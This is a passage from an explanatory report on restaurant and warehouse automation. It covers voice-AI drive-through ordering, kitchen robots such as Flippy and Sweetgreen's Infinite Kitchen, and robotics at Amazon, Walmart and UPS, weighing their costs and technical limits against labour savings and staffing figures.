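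Intouch Insight's figures partly support Cathy. Chick-fil-A had the longest average visit of the 13 chains in 2026, at 7 minutes 6 seconds, yet 98 per cent of its shoppers were satisfied. Its visits are long mainly because many cars are waiting. In 2025 its shoppers found an average of 2.7 cars ahead of them, the most at any chain, but its time per car in the queue was the shortest, at 2 minutes 36 seconds. Several employees with tablets can take orders from several cars at once, whereas voice AI at a fixed speaker post takes one order at a time. Chick-fil-A might therefore lose speed as well as friendliness if it put software at the speaker and moved those employees inside.

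### Why ordering came first

The timing fits the technical explanation best. Kiosks and apps, which do not have to understand speech, spread first. Hourly pay changed far too little between 2024 and 2026 to explain why McDonald's abandoned voice ordering and then committed to it. The software did change, and mystery shoppers found a clear improvement at other chains during part of that period.

Labour costs help to explain why chains automated ordering before cooking, since copying software costs less than building kitchen machinery. They are less useful for predicting which chains automate first. Based on labour costs, the largest chains should have led, but Checkers was taking a million orders a month with a voice system while McDonald's was still testing. Checkers had evidently avoided much of the cost of development by buying from a vendor. Wages also cannot explain the contrast between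 Chick-fil-A and McDonald's, which hire from the same pool of workers and could buy similar software.

The evidence so far suggests that automated ordering has rearranged the crew's work rather than eliminated it. Kiosks moved the cashier's work to customers, and vendors moved some of it to remote staff. Voice AI has increased suggestions to buy extra food but has not made visits faster, and the chains say that employees will do other work instead. The chains publish counts of restaurants, orders and handovers, but not paid hours, so some sites may have cut staff hours without anyone outside the company knowing.

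## Can machines cook and assemble food at a profit?

Restaurants had labour-saving machines in the kitchen long before they had kiosks at the counter. But most kitchen machines do one step, such as keeping oil at the right temperature, and leave handling the food to a cook. Engineers have tried to automate more of this work with robot arms that work a single station and conveyor lines that assemble a whole meal. Both were in use in 2026, but in few restaurants.

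### Machines that do one step

A timed fryer heats the oil and, when the food is done, sounds an alarm or lifts the basket. A two-sided grill cooks both sides of a burger at once, so nobody has to flip it. An automatic drinks machine drops a cup, adds ice and pours the size ordered. Crew members still fill the baskets, lay out the patties, press on the lids, restock the machines and clean them. Two-sided grills were already making burger flipping obsolete at McDonald's and other chains a decade ago, according to Reuters' *Even With Rising Wages, Robot Revolution Skips Restaurants* (2016).

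These machines work well because heat and time are easy to control. They don't have to see or grip the food. They typically cost thousands or tens of thousands of dollars, far less than an automated line, and they fit where the old equipment stood.

Chipotle, a Mexican-style chain, is installing a package of such equipment: a two-sided grill, a three-pan rice cooker and a high-capacity fryer. The package was in about 600 restaurants in spring 2026, according to Restaurant Dive. *From AI to catering* (Cansler, 2026) reports that it was in more than 1,700 by October, and that the chain was aiming for about 2,000 by the end of the year. Chipotle told Restaurant Business that the grill cuts cooking time by about 75 per cent for chicken and 50 per cent for steak. The grill is also eight inches smaller than the old one, though somewhat more expensive.

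A shorter cooking time doesn't save the same amount of labour, since a cook can do other things while the chicken is on the grill. Part of the benefit is that the kitchen runs out of food less often. According to Fast Casual, Chipotle is putting the saved time into service instead of cutting hours, and claims that sales growth is two to four percentage points higher at restaurants with the package than elsewhere. That would add $40,000 to $80,000 in sales at a restaurant with annual sales of $2 million. But Chipotle chose which restaurants went first, as Taco Bell did with voice AI, and that choice may explain part of the difference.

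In more than 500 restaurants, the chain is also testing software that forecasts demand and shows the crew how much to cook and when. This automates a manager's judgement, but people still do the cooking.

### A robot arm at the fryer

Miso Robotics unveiled Flippy in 2017 as an arm that flipped burgers, then adapted it to frying. Frying suits a robot better, because the food arrives frozen in similar pieces and the basket's handle is always in the same place. The arm lowers the basket into the oil, lifts it out after a set time and empties it. Miso says the third version can fry and portion more than 40 menu items and that staff have to deal with the equipment 90 per cent less often. Staff still have to stock it, bag the food, clean the station and restart the robot after a jam.

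*Meet your new robot fry cooks* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that a restaurant can rent Flippy, Miso's frying robot, for about $5,000 a month. If cooks earn $20 an hour, the robot has to save about eight hours of labour a day to cover the rent. At the median wage for fast-food cooks, $14.49, it has to save more than 11. Few fry cooks spend that long frying. Miso's chief executive, Rich Hull, says Flippy can double a cook's output, but that helps only if the restaurant can sell twice as many fries.

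Cheaper robot arms would not necessarily lower the rent much. Hull says that an arm cost $80,000 to produce five years ago and costs 80 per cent less now, which would be about $16,000. Just over three months' rent would cover that, but the rent also has to pay for the rest of the station, installation, software and repairs. Miso relies on technicians from another company, Roboworx, to install and service the robots, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Miso and Roboworx Team to Deliver Comprehensive Restaurant Automation Solutions* (2025).

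The number of Flippys in use has barely changed. Miso reported 17 units about two years before Rogelberg's article. According to a regulatory filing cited by Restaurant Dive, the robot was in only 13 restaurants at the start of 2025. Miso announced 20 locations that June, with more installations due every week until the end of September, yet it had 14 units at the end of the year. White Castle alone had once said it wanted Flippy in a third of its 350 restaurants. Miso's net revenue in 2024 was about $385,000, equal to a year's rent on six or seven robots at the current rate. Hull blames the weak year on developing the third version and describes demand as "massive".

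The robot can already handle frying. By March 2026 it had fried more than 5 million baskets in restaurants, according to a company announcement reported in Fast Casual's *Miso Robotics’ Flippy Fry Station robot surpasses 5M baskets* (2026). The numbers are probably low because a robot that only fries saves most restaurants too few hours of work.

Kernel, a vegan restaurant in Manhattan, used a robot arm to put food in the oven and then on an assembly line, where employees finished the order. Three people still worked alongside the arm, at a starting wage of $25 an hour, according to *Restaurant robots are the ‘vanguard of automation,’ top analyst says* (Rogelberg, 2024). Kernel closed within a year of opening and became a sandwich shop that relied more on people.

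In 2024 Chipotle introduced Autocado, a machine that cuts, cores and peels avocados, at one restaurant. It takes 26 seconds per avocado, according to Fortune (2024), so 100 avocados take about 43 minutes. Employees still mash them by hand. The machine saves time only if the crew can prepare something else while it runs, and someone has to clean it afterwards. Chipotle said feedback would determine how far it expanded the trial. Two years later, it was installing grills, rice cookers and fryers by the hundred.

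### Lines that assemble a whole bowl

Sweetgreen's Infinite Kitchen is the most ambitious kitchen machine in regular use at a US chain. A conveyor carries a bowl beneath a row of dispensers, and each drops a measured portion of an ingredient. Employees prepare the ingredients and load the dispensers. Nation's Restaurant News reported that at the first automated restaurant, employees also added herbs and avocado at the end of the line, and a host, a new position for the chain, helped customers.

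Sweetgreen says its automated line can make 500 bowls an hour. Marc Lore, whose food company Wonder now owns the technology, told Fortune (2026) that one person could make perhaps 30 to 45. By his figures, the machine replaces at least 11 people, but only when customers order 500 bowls an hour. On its second-quarter results call, Sweetgreen (2026) said that in June 2026 its busiest restaurants made just over 60 meals an hour at peak times on the front line, which mainly serves walk-in customers. It said its best restaurants exceeded 250 an hour only on their busiest days. Even at 250 an hour, half of the machine's capacity would be idle. Sweetgreen raised peak front-line output from the low 50s to just over 60 in a single month by managing its crews more closely, without new machines.

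An Infinite Kitchen adds $450,000 to $550,000 to the cost of a restaurant. The lower figure is roughly a year's starting pay for 13 full-time kitchen workers at $16.63 an hour, the wage Restaurant Dive found in a Sweetgreen job advertisement. Sweetgreen expected the machine to raise a restaurant's profit margin by at least seven percentage points. Revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about $2.7 million a year per restaurant, so a seven-point increase would add $188,000 a year to profit and repay a $500,000 machine in a little under three years.

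If the whole gain came from saving labour at $20 an hour, each restaurant would have to cut about 26 paid hours a day, roughly a quarter of its labour costs. Some of the gain comes from elsewhere, such as more accurate portions. Early results also include the effect of kiosks, which Jonathan Neman, Sweetgreen's chief executive, believed had contributed to the improvement at the first two sites, according to Nation's Restaurant News. The first automated restaurant had a margin of 26 per cent, against a chain average of 20.4 per cent, but it was also new, and the company had a strong incentive to run it well.

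Sweetgreen's overall results cannot show whether the claim is right. Only 35 of its 287 restaurants had the machine in mid-2026, so a seven-point gain at each would raise the chain's margin by less than one point. Meanwhile, Fast Casual's *Sweetgreen sales slip again in Q3, October comps turn positive* (2026) reports that falling sales and higher labour costs pushed that margin down to 10.4 per cent in the third quarter. The machine can reduce labour costs, but it cannot make up for lost customers, and its purchase cost stays the same when sales fall.

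Sweetgreen bought Spyce, the unit that developed the machine, for about $70 million in 2021 and has sold it to Wonder for $100 million in cash plus shares valued at $86.4 million. The deal closed on December 29, 2025. Sweetgreen was losing money and no longer wanted to carry the development costs, but it kept the right to buy the machines at cost plus about 5 per cent, according to Restaurant Business' *Sweetgreen to sell Spyce technology company to Wonder for $186.4M*. This suggests that a chain with fewer than 300 restaurants was too small to pay for developing the technology, so the sale is poor evidence that the technology failed.

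Automation at Sweetgreen is far behind the company's early hopes. In 2023 Neman predicted that all its restaurants would be automated within five years, according to QSR. The company now expects to add about ten restaurants in 2026, net of closures, and about five in 2027. Roughly half of the 2026 openings will have an Infinite Kitchen. Converting an existing restaurant costs more than fitting the machine in a new one, so opening fewer restaurants also slows automation.

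Chipotle has tested a similar line, developed with the company Hyphen, in another restaurant. The machine fills bowls and salads for online orders while employees make burritos and quesadillas. Bowls and salads made up 65 per cent of Chipotle's digital orders in 2024, and digital orders made up 38.8 per cent of sales in the third quarter of 2026. On those figures, the machine could assemble about a quarter of what a typical restaurant sells.

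### Why a bowl is easier than a burger

Bowls are easy for a machine to fill because they are open at the top and hold whatever falls in. The customer won't notice if the chickpeas land a centimetre to the left, so the machine mainly has to control the amount, which it can do by weight or timing. Drinks are easier still, because liquid flows to fill the cup.

A burger's ingredients have to stay stacked, so a machine must centre the patty on a soft bun, spread the sauce, place slippery slices of tomato on top and close the bun without crushing it. It must then wrap the burger in paper. A tortilla wrap needs even more handling, because someone has to fold the thin tortilla over a loose filling and roll it tightly without tearing it. Dispensers could portion the filling, but a person would still have to fold the tortilla.

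Sweetgreen's menu has moved towards this harder kind of work. In 2026 it launched wraps across the chain, starting at $10.95 in some markets, to attract customers who had tired of bowls or found them expensive. Wraps were soon in about 20 per cent of orders. The company said they slowed service for only about four weeks and increased the number of purchases by about five percentage points. A machine bought for the current menu may not be able to make the next popular item, whereas a crew can learn a new item in a few days.

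### Zume and Creator

Zume, a Californian pizza company, made an early attempt to automate assembly. In 2016 its robots squirted and spread tomato sauce and moved pizzas into the oven, while people added the cheese and toppings. Getting the robots to spread the sauce without splashing had taken months. Zume expected them to make pizzas without help within six months. It also expected its labour costs to fall eventually to about 14 per cent of revenue, half the share at its competitors.

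According to Reuters, a new Zume site would cost $750,000 to $1 million, compared with $250,000 to $300,000 for a Domino's. If each site sold $1 million worth of pizza a year, the promised labour saving would be $140,000 a year. At that rate, Zume would need three to five years to recover the extra cost, even if the robots needed no repairs and could be made to add the toppings. Zume stopped making pizza in 2020 and shut down in 2023, after expensive ventures into food packaging and baking pizza in delivery vans. Its failure had several causes, but even its own forecasts left little room for error against a cheap, well-run rival.

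Creator, originally called Momentum Machines, made burgers in San Francisco. Its machine cooked the patty, sliced the toppings and assembled the burger, while employees loaded ingredients and served customers. Creator showed that a machine can assemble a burger if engineers design the restaurant and the menu around it. The restaurant has since closed, but it opened in an office district less than two years before the pandemic emptied the area, so its closure is weak evidence of whether the machine could have made money in normal conditions.

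### Space, cleaning and idle hours

In a narrow kitchen, a large machine can slow down everyone who has to walk around it. Miso's latest Flippy takes up about half the floor space of the previous one, which suggests that size had been limiting sales. Ajay Agrawal, an economist at the University of Toronto, told Rogelberg that owners need to redesign the whole system to benefit fully from robots. His point fits the putty-clay account of why kitchens change mainly when new restaurants replace old ones.

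Cleaning uses up some of the labour that a machine saves. The US Food and Drug Administration's model Food Code, which individual states adapt, generally requires restaurants to clean surfaces that touch perishable food at least every four hours. A cook can wash a knife and a chopping board in a minute or two, but a line with dozens of dispensers has many more parts to remove and wash. Miso brought in the hygiene company Ecolab to make Flippy quicker to clean, according to The Robot Report.

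Breakdowns are also worse in a kitchen than in many factories, because customers are waiting. Colleagues can cover for a sick cook, but if the only assembly line jams at noon, the restaurant may have to stop selling most of its menu. In the 1980s Burger King designed machines to take orders, cook and package burgers, portion fries and serve drinks. New managers shelved the project before it had been broadly tested. Nelson Marchioli, a former executive, later told Reuters that people had worried it would be a "maintenance nightmare".

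When there are few orders, a cook can switch to other tasks, but a fry robot stands idle. Some makers of automated kitchens are therefore looking for places without long quiet periods. Slawsky (2026) reports in *Tord Olav Dønnum on the future of autonomous foodservice* that Shin Starr, which builds kitchens that cook Korean food, is targeting airports and round-the-clock demand.

### McDonald's adds handwork

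While McDonald's prepares to automate drive-through ordering, it is considering more manual work in the kitchen. It has tested hand-breaded chicken strips in Chicago and some other markets, according to Restaurant Business, and showed franchisees a hand-breaded version of its McCrispy chicken sandwich in June 2026. A worker normally moistens each piece, coats it, shakes off the excess and lays it in the fryer. The pieces are soft, wet and uneven, so they would be much harder for a robot to handle than frozen portions.

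McDonald's hopes to save 50 hours a week on ordering. If breading a piece of chicken takes 20 seconds (an invented figure), workers could bread 9,000 pieces in that time, or nearly 1,300 a day. McDonald's wants to compete with specialists such as Dave's Hot Chicken, and evidently thinks that fresher chicken might earn more than a smaller wage bill would save.

### What would settle the question

Labour costs best explain why kitchen machines that already work are still rare. A robot can fry and a conveyor can fill bowls, but most restaurants are not busy for long enough each day to save the labour that would pay for the machines. Technical limits better explain why chains have automated bowls before burgers and wraps. Chipotle's decision to put saved time into service and McDonald's plans for breading also support the view that firms rearrange work, although neither company has published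 the data on paid hours that would confirm it.

Wonder may soon provide a better test. It planned to try the Infinite Kitchen in New York in 2026 and install 50 to 100 in 2027, according to Restaurant Business, and hopes to extend the automation to fryers, ovens and woks. The case that kitchen robots save too little would be much weaker if Wonder's automated kitchens used far fewer paid hours per meal than similar kitchens without the machines, counting loading, cleaning and repairs, and if the savings covered the full cost at ordinary sales volumes. It would be an even stronger test if a large burger chain converted a hundred existing restaurants without shrinking its menu. If that chain cut enough paid hours to cover the cost of the machines within a few years, cost and technical difficulty would no longer be convincing reasons to expect kitchens to keep their present crews.

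## Which warehouse tasks still need people?

At Amazon, which has built more warehouse robots than any other retailer, machines now do most of the carrying and much of the sorting, but people still handle nearly every item on its way into and out of storage. If labour costs alone decided what firms automate, warehouses would have very few people left. A large fulfilment centre has enough workers on each task for small time savings to add up to whole shifts, and enough work to keep machines busy for most of the day, whereas a kitchen robot stands idle between mealtimes.

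### Why walking went first

In a conventional warehouse, a picker walks from shelf to shelf with a cart and a list. Suppose finding, taking and scanning an item takes 10 seconds, and walking to the next shelf takes 20 (both figures are invented). The picker collects 120 items an hour. If machines brought the shelves to the picker without any waiting, the same person could collect 360 items an hour, still picking each one by hand.

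Amazon paid $775 million for Kiva Systems in 2012 for its flat, wheeled robots, which drive under a shelving unit, lift it and carry it to a worker at the edge of the storage area. The worker takes out the item for each order, as Oitzman (2025) explains in *Amazon's Vulcan robot uses force sensing to stow items*, and other workers refill the shelves by hand. The robots' job is easy by the standards of robotics, because all the shelving units have the same base and people stay out of the area where the robots drive. Moving between shelves took up most of the picker's time and was also the task machines could do most reliably, so on both the labour-cost and the technical view it should have been automated first.

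Other warehouses have automated part of the walking without rebuilding their storage. *CARVS* (2026), a paper on routing robots through busy aisles, describes sites where wheeled robots carry plastic crates between fixed shelves and packing stations. People still pick and pack there, because the products vary so much in size, shape and wrapping that grippers can't handle all of them reliably.

Amazon's workforce grew after the robots arrived. Managers at its warehouse in Tracy, California, expected to employ 1,000 people when it opened, but later employed more than 3,000, according to KQED. One manager said that faster service had attracted more orders, which required more workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the productivity effect. However, online shopping was growing so fast that the warehouse would probably have needed extra staff anyway.

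### Sorting, carts and packing

An item is much easier for a machine to handle once it is sealed in a package, because the package has a label and usually a flat surface that a suction cup can grip. Amazon's Robin arm picks packages out of a pile and puts them onto the next machine for sorting. Amazon says more than 1,000 of these arms have sorted over two billion packages. Such volumes also make the arms easier to improve. *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (2025) compared two ways of choosing a grip on a similar arm with eight suction cups, with a million packages in each group. A restaurant with one fry robot would take years to collect that much data.

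Another arm, Cardinal, takes packages of up to 50 pounds from a chute, reads their labels and fits them into the cart for the right truck. A floor robot called Proteus then takes the cart to the loading dock, according to FreightWaves' *Robots drive $10B Amazon investment for European fulfillment centers*. Unlike Kiva's robots, Proteus drives among people and steers around them. Inbound Logistics (2026) reports that it was in use at 25 US fulfilment centres in July 2026, four years after Amazon introduced it. Amazon has designed a new version to work beyond the dock. The existing one has to stop and charge for about 15 minutes every two hours. Amazon says it also depends on teams of people, including "floor monitors", to keep it running.

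Packing is partly automated. At Amazon's newest sites, machines wrap products in paper packaging. *Behind the scenes of Amazon's automated Washington warehouse* (Stroh, 2026) describes similar machines at a site in Kent that can handle a million items a day. A machine that wraps one item at a time suits an order for a single book, but an order for a lamp, a jar and a T-shirt is harder because somebody has to arrange the objects so that none breaks. Anthropic found that packing is one of the few jobs in which robots already compete on cost. Much of the task is regular enough for a machine, and large warehouses do it all day.

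Sorting is far less automated in Amazon's delivery stations, the local depots where drivers collect their parcels. GeekWire found in August 2026 that the stations were still mostly manual, and that workers often sorted parcels by hand and loaded them into bags. The reason is probably cost, since each depot is smaller than a fulfilment centre and has to sort most of its parcels in the few hours before the vans leave. Technical limits are a weak explanation, because the parcels are as easy to grip as those in a fulfilment centre.

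Business Insider has reported on an internal Amazon plan, Project Tetromino, for fully automated delivery stations, including a $103 million pilot site in 2028. That sum would pay about 250 full-time workers $20 an hour for ten years, so the pilot would pay for itself only at a very busy depot. Later sites might cost less. Amazon says the reported details are inaccurate and the project is one of many early ideas.

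### Emptying a truck

Unloading trailers is heavy work that many firms would like to automate, but the boxes shift during the journey and may be stacked in any order. A robot has to decide which box it can remove without bringing down the rest. It must also work in a narrow space that engineers often cannot redesign, because the trailer belongs to someone else.

The most advanced machines for unloading trailers avoid having to deal with varied items by handling only cardboard boxes. The logistics company DHL uses Stretch, a wheeled arm with suction cups made by Boston Dynamics, and agreed in 2025 to buy 1,000 more. DHL says Stretch can unload up to 700 boxes an hour, though the average would depend on how often boxes collapse or jam. Amazon is testing automated unloading at a centre in Dortmund, Germany, and Digital Commerce 360 lists a machine called Tipper that empties carts at delivery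 stations. Emptying carts is easier to automate than emptying trailers, because a firm can design its own carts to fit the machine.

### Putting items into crowded bins

Amazon stows items more than 14 billion times a year and keeps over a million different products in a single warehouse, mixed together to save space. The fabric shelves are divided into bins, with elastic bands across the front to keep items from falling out when a robot moves the shelf. A worker stretches the band with one hand, pushes the contents aside and slides in the new item with the other.

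Vulcan, which Amazon unveiled in May 2025, divides this movement among several machines. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes the stowing version in unusual detail. A person takes each item out of its crate, checks it for damage and puts it on a belt, which carries it to a rack of 32 slots. Cameras photograph the shelf, and software estimates how much room the robot could make in each bin, then chooses an item that should fit. One machine pulls the elastic aside. A robot arm pushes the bin's contents over with a thin metal plank, then feeds in the item from between two paddles with small conveyor belts on their surfaces.

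The arm needs a sense of touch because cameras cannot show how far a pile of clothes will squash. Estimates of a bin's free space based on images alone were too low by 36 millimetres on average. When the robot had already pushed against the bin's contents and measured their resistance, the average error fell almost to zero. Individual estimates still varied nearly as much as before, so the robot still misjudged many bins.

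Hudson and colleagues, who work for Amazon, had people check the results of 100,000 attempts in a working warehouse.

| Result of the attempt | Share |
|---|---|
| Item stowed correctly | 85.9% |
| Item did not fit and stayed in the gripper | 9.3% |
| An item fell to the floor | 3.8% |
| Other fault, such as an item sticking out of the bin | 0.8% |
| An item was damaged | 0.2% |

About two-thirds of the failures were harmless, because the robot returned the item to the rack and could try another bin. The robot succeeded on 91 per cent of attempts to put an item into free space, but on only 67 per cent when it had to push things aside first.

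In March 2025 each robot stowed 224 items an hour, while people on the same floor averaged 243. One person can feed three robots, which together stow 672 items an hour, nearly three times as many as a person stowing by hand.

The faults reduce this advantage. At these rates, three robots would drop, damage or misplace something about 38 times an hour. If each fault takes a worker one minute to fix (an invented figure), the 672 items require an hour and 38 minutes of labour. That is about 410 items per hour of human work, or 70 per cent more than by hand, before counting repairs to the robots. People drop things too, but Hudson and colleagues give no human error rate, so the true advantage may be somewhat larger.

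Damage is rare but expensive. If robots did all 14 billion stows a year, they would damage about 34 million items at the measured damage rate. Hudson and colleagues accept that the system is commercially viable only if damage stays very low. They think some of the causes, such as gripping light boxes too hard, are easy to fix. Damage to books is harder to prevent, because a page can catch on the next item and fold back.

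The robot can be useful without doing every stow. People are quick with small items at waist height and slow when they have to crouch or climb a step ladder. Hudson and colleagues estimate that if robots filled only the top rows, human workers would stow 4.5 per cent faster. Amazon has followed this approach. *Amazon's layoffs and leaked AI plans beg the question* (Del Rey, 2025) reports that in November 2025 Vulcan was working in only a couple of buildings, where it handled the top and bottom shelves and people did the rest.

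*Amazon's Vulcan Robot is Set to Revolutionize Order Fulfillment* (Leonida, 2025) reports that a trial in Spokane, Washington, grew from six robots to 30. If all 30 worked 20 hours a day at the measured speed, they would stow about 134,000 items, a third of one per cent of Amazon's daily total. Fortune (2025) reported plans to install more in the United States and Germany in 2026, but even several hundred would do only a small share of the stowing.

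### Taking the right item out

Picking gives the robot less choice than stowing. When Vulcan stows, it can match any of 32 items to any of up to 52 bins and leave the awkward combinations for later. When a robot picks, it has to retrieve the product the customer ordered. If the only copy is behind a bag of dog food, the robot has to reach it or needs help. Amazon can reduce the problem by keeping popular products on several shelves and using whichever copy is easiest to reach.

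The picking version of Vulcan uses a suction cup, and a camera beside it checks that the robot has taken the right item and no others. Amazon says Vulcan can pick and stow about 75 per cent of the types of items the company stores, at speeds comparable to its employees'. When the robot cannot move an item, it alerts a person. The speed claim agrees with the measurements for stowing, but Amazon has not published an equally detailed account of picking.

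A robot that can pick three-quarters of item types could pick every item in only 42 per cent of three-item orders, if those types make up three-quarters of the items ordered and the items in an order are unrelated. People have to stay near the robots to pick the rest. They save the most time when the software sends them the difficult shelves directly, rather than after a robot has failed.

Sparrow, an older Amazon robotic arm, does an easier task. According to Amazon, it moves single items from open containers into the containers for particular orders, so it doesn't have to reach past elastic bands into a deep bin. When Amazon introduced Sparrow in 2022, it said the arm could handle about 65 per cent of the company's products. Sparrow and Vulcan together could eventually do much of the handling between the truck and the packing machine, but a worker would still have to check incoming goods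 and deal with items that leak, tear or don't match their barcodes.

### A million robots and 670 workers a site

Amazon had more than one million robots by mid-2025, compared with 1.56 million employees, according to The Independent's *Amazon Optimus Prime!*. The comparison is misleading because, as BTW Media points out, the million includes very different machines. A wheeled platform that carries shelves and an arm that sorts packages each count as one robot. The thousand or so Robin arms make up about 0.1 per cent of the total.

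Amazon's robots also play some part in about 75 per cent of its deliveries. Fortune (2024) described the same percentage as the share of orders that start in a building with robots. By that definition, an order counts even if a robot only brought the shelf and people did everything else. The percentage shows how widely Amazon has adopted robots, but it is a poor measure of how much work they do.

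Staffing per building is more informative, but it can also mislead. The average Amazon facility had about 670 workers in 2025, the lowest in 16 years, according to The Independent's *Amazon 'plans to replace more than half a million workers with robots'*. Del Rey notes that the average fell partly because Amazon opened more small delivery stations. If a company with ten warehouses of 2,000 people each opened 20 depots of 200 each, its average would fall from 2,000 to 800, even though it had hired 4,000 people and replaced nobody.

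A 2025 Wall Street Journal analysis found that the number of packages Amazon ships itself rose from about 175 per employee in 2015 to about 3,870. This does not show a 22-fold rise in productivity, because the 2015 figure leaves out some of what Amazon's warehouses sent out. Amazon had roughly 231,000 employees at the end of that year, so 175 packages each comes to only about 40 million, but Amazon said its warehouses had shipped more than a billion items that year for outside sellers alone.

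The ratio counts only packages that Amazon ships itself. In 2015 this excluded most Amazon orders, because UPS, the US Postal Service and other carriers delivered them. Amazon then built its own delivery network. At the end of 2024, the ratio was 3,870 packages for each of 1.56 million employees, or about six billion packages. Since 2015, the number of packages counted had grown about 150-fold and the number of employees nearly sevenfold. Most of the increase in packages per employee therefore reflects Amazon taking over deliveries from other companies.

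The employee count is also a problem because it includes programmers and office staff but leaves out most of the people who drive Amazon's vans, who work for contractors. The packages those drivers deliver are still counted in the ratio. Items picked, packed and shipped per paid warehouse hour would measure the robots' effect much better.

### What Amazon planned

The best evidence comes from internal Amazon documents that The New York Times reported on in October 2025. A blog post by apicciano, *Amazon Plans to Replace More Than Half a Million Jobs with Robots*, reproduces the report. Amazon's automation team expected the company to need over 160,000 fewer new hires in the United States by 2027. Executives told the board that they hoped to keep the US workforce from growing until 2033 while selling twice as many products, which would eliminate the need for more than 600,000 hires.

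The plan was therefore mostly to avoid new hiring, rather than to replace 600,000 workers as headlines said. It was still very ambitious, because doubling sales in eight years with the same workforce would require Amazon to raise sales per employee by about 9 per cent every year.

The documents project savings of $12.6 billion between 2025 and 2027, or about 30 cents an item, as Robotics & Automation News (2025) also reports. The automation plan would cost less than $10 billion. If the 160,000 avoided jobs build up steadily over the three years, they amount to 240,000 years of work, and the savings are about $52,500 per year of work. A full-time worker on $19.50 an hour, the starting wage at one of Amazon's newest warehouses, earns $40,560 a year before payroll taxes and benefits. Most of the projected savings therefore appear to come from labour, as assumed in the break-even rule.

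That warehouse, in Shreveport, Louisiana, was the model for the plan. It had about 1,000 robots, and the documents show that Amazon employed a quarter fewer people there in 2024 than it would have needed without automation. Amazon expected the reduction to reach about half in 2026 and planned to copy the design at about 40 sites by the end of 2027.

Automation at Amazon's Shreveport warehouse added far fewer jobs than it made unnecessary, though Amazon prefers to talk about the new ones. The site has 30 per cent more maintenance and engineering roles than an older warehouse, according to eWeek's *Amazon's Robot Fleet Hits 1-Million Milestone, Boosts Efficiency by 10%*. Shreveport had about 2,000 employees, of whom just over 160 were robotics technicians. If those technicians are the group that grew by 30 per cent, the increase is fewer than 40 people. The site needs a quarter fewer workers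 overall, so about 670 jobs were never created. The new jobs are better paid, with technicians earning at least $24.45 an hour, about five dollars above the starting wage.

Stone Mountain, near Atlanta, shows what the plan could mean for an existing warehouse. It had roughly 4,000 workers. After new robots were installed, Amazon projected that it would handle 10 per cent more items with up to 1,200 fewer people, a reduction it intended to make through attrition. At the old rate, the extra items would have raised the number of workers needed to about 4,400, compared with as few as 2,800 under the projection. That difference of 1,600 consists of 1,200 jobs displaced, even though Amazon planned no layoffs, and 400 hires avoided.

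Amazon answered that the documents were incomplete and reflected the view of one team that was not involved in hiring. It also pointed to its plan to fill 250,000 positions for the 2025 holidays, but holiday jobs are mostly temporary and are weak evidence of how many people Amazon will need in 2033. Udit Madan, who runs Amazon's operations, argued more convincingly that the company has often used savings from automation to create jobs elsewhere, such as in rural delivery depots. This may prove true for the company as a whole, but jobs elsewhere would not help someone looking for work near Stone Mountain.

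The projections, including Amazon's own prediction of fewer employees at Stone Mountain, also conflict with what the company has said in public. Del Rey asked Tye Brady, the chief technologist of Amazon's robotics division, whether a warehouse with 1,000 employees might have fewer as robots like Vulcan took on more work. "Not less," Brady told him, explaining that more robots would mean more orders and more exceptions for people to handle.

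### What has happened since

Progress in the following year was uneven. On October 22, 2025, Amazon announced Blue Jay, a system that coordinated several robot arms. By February 25, 2026, it had stopped using the system, according to an update to Greenawalt (2025), *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon's latest robotics and AI technology*. Amazon said it would reuse the underlying technology. In April, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote to shareholders that the company was "still in the early stages" of using robotics. GeekWire reported in August that Amazon planned to more than double its fleet of robot arms during 2026. Those additional arms matter more than another hundred thousand floor robots would, because arms do the kind of work that people still do.

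In October 2026 Amazon announced its biggest-ever Christmas recruitment, according to *Amazon is planning its biggest-ever hiring plan for Christmas 2026 workers* (Hale, 2026). This makes a sudden collapse in warehouse jobs look unlikely, but it doesn't contradict the documents, in which Stone Mountain was expected to rely more on temporary staff after its refit. A company that keeps fewer permanent workers may need more temporary ones at Christmas.

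At Amazon's Tracy warehouse, hundreds of robots now carry goods and sort packages, and more of the human work is monitoring, maintenance and troubleshooting, according to Stenlund's *Robotar dominerar på Amazons lagergolv* (2026). IBTimes UK's *'Who Knows?'* (2026) reports that Mohammed Khan, a senior manager there, did not know if machines would one day take over the work, or even his own job. New sites still need many people. Amazon plans a $536 million robotic warehouse in Australia that will employ more than 1,000, according to *Inside Amazon's $536M Robotic Warehouse Where Humans Still Run the Show* (Ofonagoro, Abdullahi and colleagues, 2026).

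Staffing at Shreveport would be the best check on the plan. If by the end of 2026 the site has about half the workers a conventional warehouse would need for the same volume, the forecast for the other 40 sites becomes much more believable.

### Walmart's boxes

Walmart has automated a different kind of warehouse, the regional distribution centres that mainly supply its shops and so handle full cases of goods. In 2022 it agreed to install systems from the robotics company Symbotic in all 42 of them. Robot arms take the cases off incoming pallets, small vehicles store them in dense racks, and other arms stack them on pallets for each shop. The software can arrange a pallet to match the shop's aisles, which also saves shop staff some walking.

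Walmart stores soup by the case, in regular cardboard boxes, so it can automate storage and retrieval without a robot that feels its way into a crowded bin, as Amazon would need for individual cans. Some of the difficult handling still happens later, when shop workers open the cases and fill the shelves, and when customers pick out their own groceries.

Walmart predicted in 2023 that automation across its supply chain could cut its average unit costs by about 20 per cent. In 2025 it said it expected its total workforce, about 2.1 million people worldwide, to stay roughly flat for three years while sales grew. Like Amazon, it would avoid hiring people it would otherwise have needed. But most of Walmart's employees work in shops, so the total could stay flat even if its warehouses lost many jobs.

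### UPS closes buildings

UPS is a clearer case of falling employment, but robots are only part of the cause. It cut about 48,000 jobs in 2025 and closed 93 buildings. In January 2026 it announced up to 30,000 more job cuts and another 24 closures in the first half of the year. It was also moving parcels from older buildings to automated hubs, where belts and scanners do most of the sorting. By the end of 2025, about two-thirds of its US volume went through automated buildings, where UPS said each parcel cost 28 per cent less to process.

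UPS had also decided to carry fewer than half as many parcels for Amazon by mid-2026, because many of them earned it too little. A network with fewer parcels needs fewer drivers, sorters and buildings, even with no new machines. When parcels become scarce, it also makes sense to close the old manual buildings and keep the automated ones full. Some of the 28 per cent may come from that, since a full building costs less per parcel than a half-empty one. The job cuts are therefore a poor measure of how many people the machines replaced.

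### Kroger did not have enough orders

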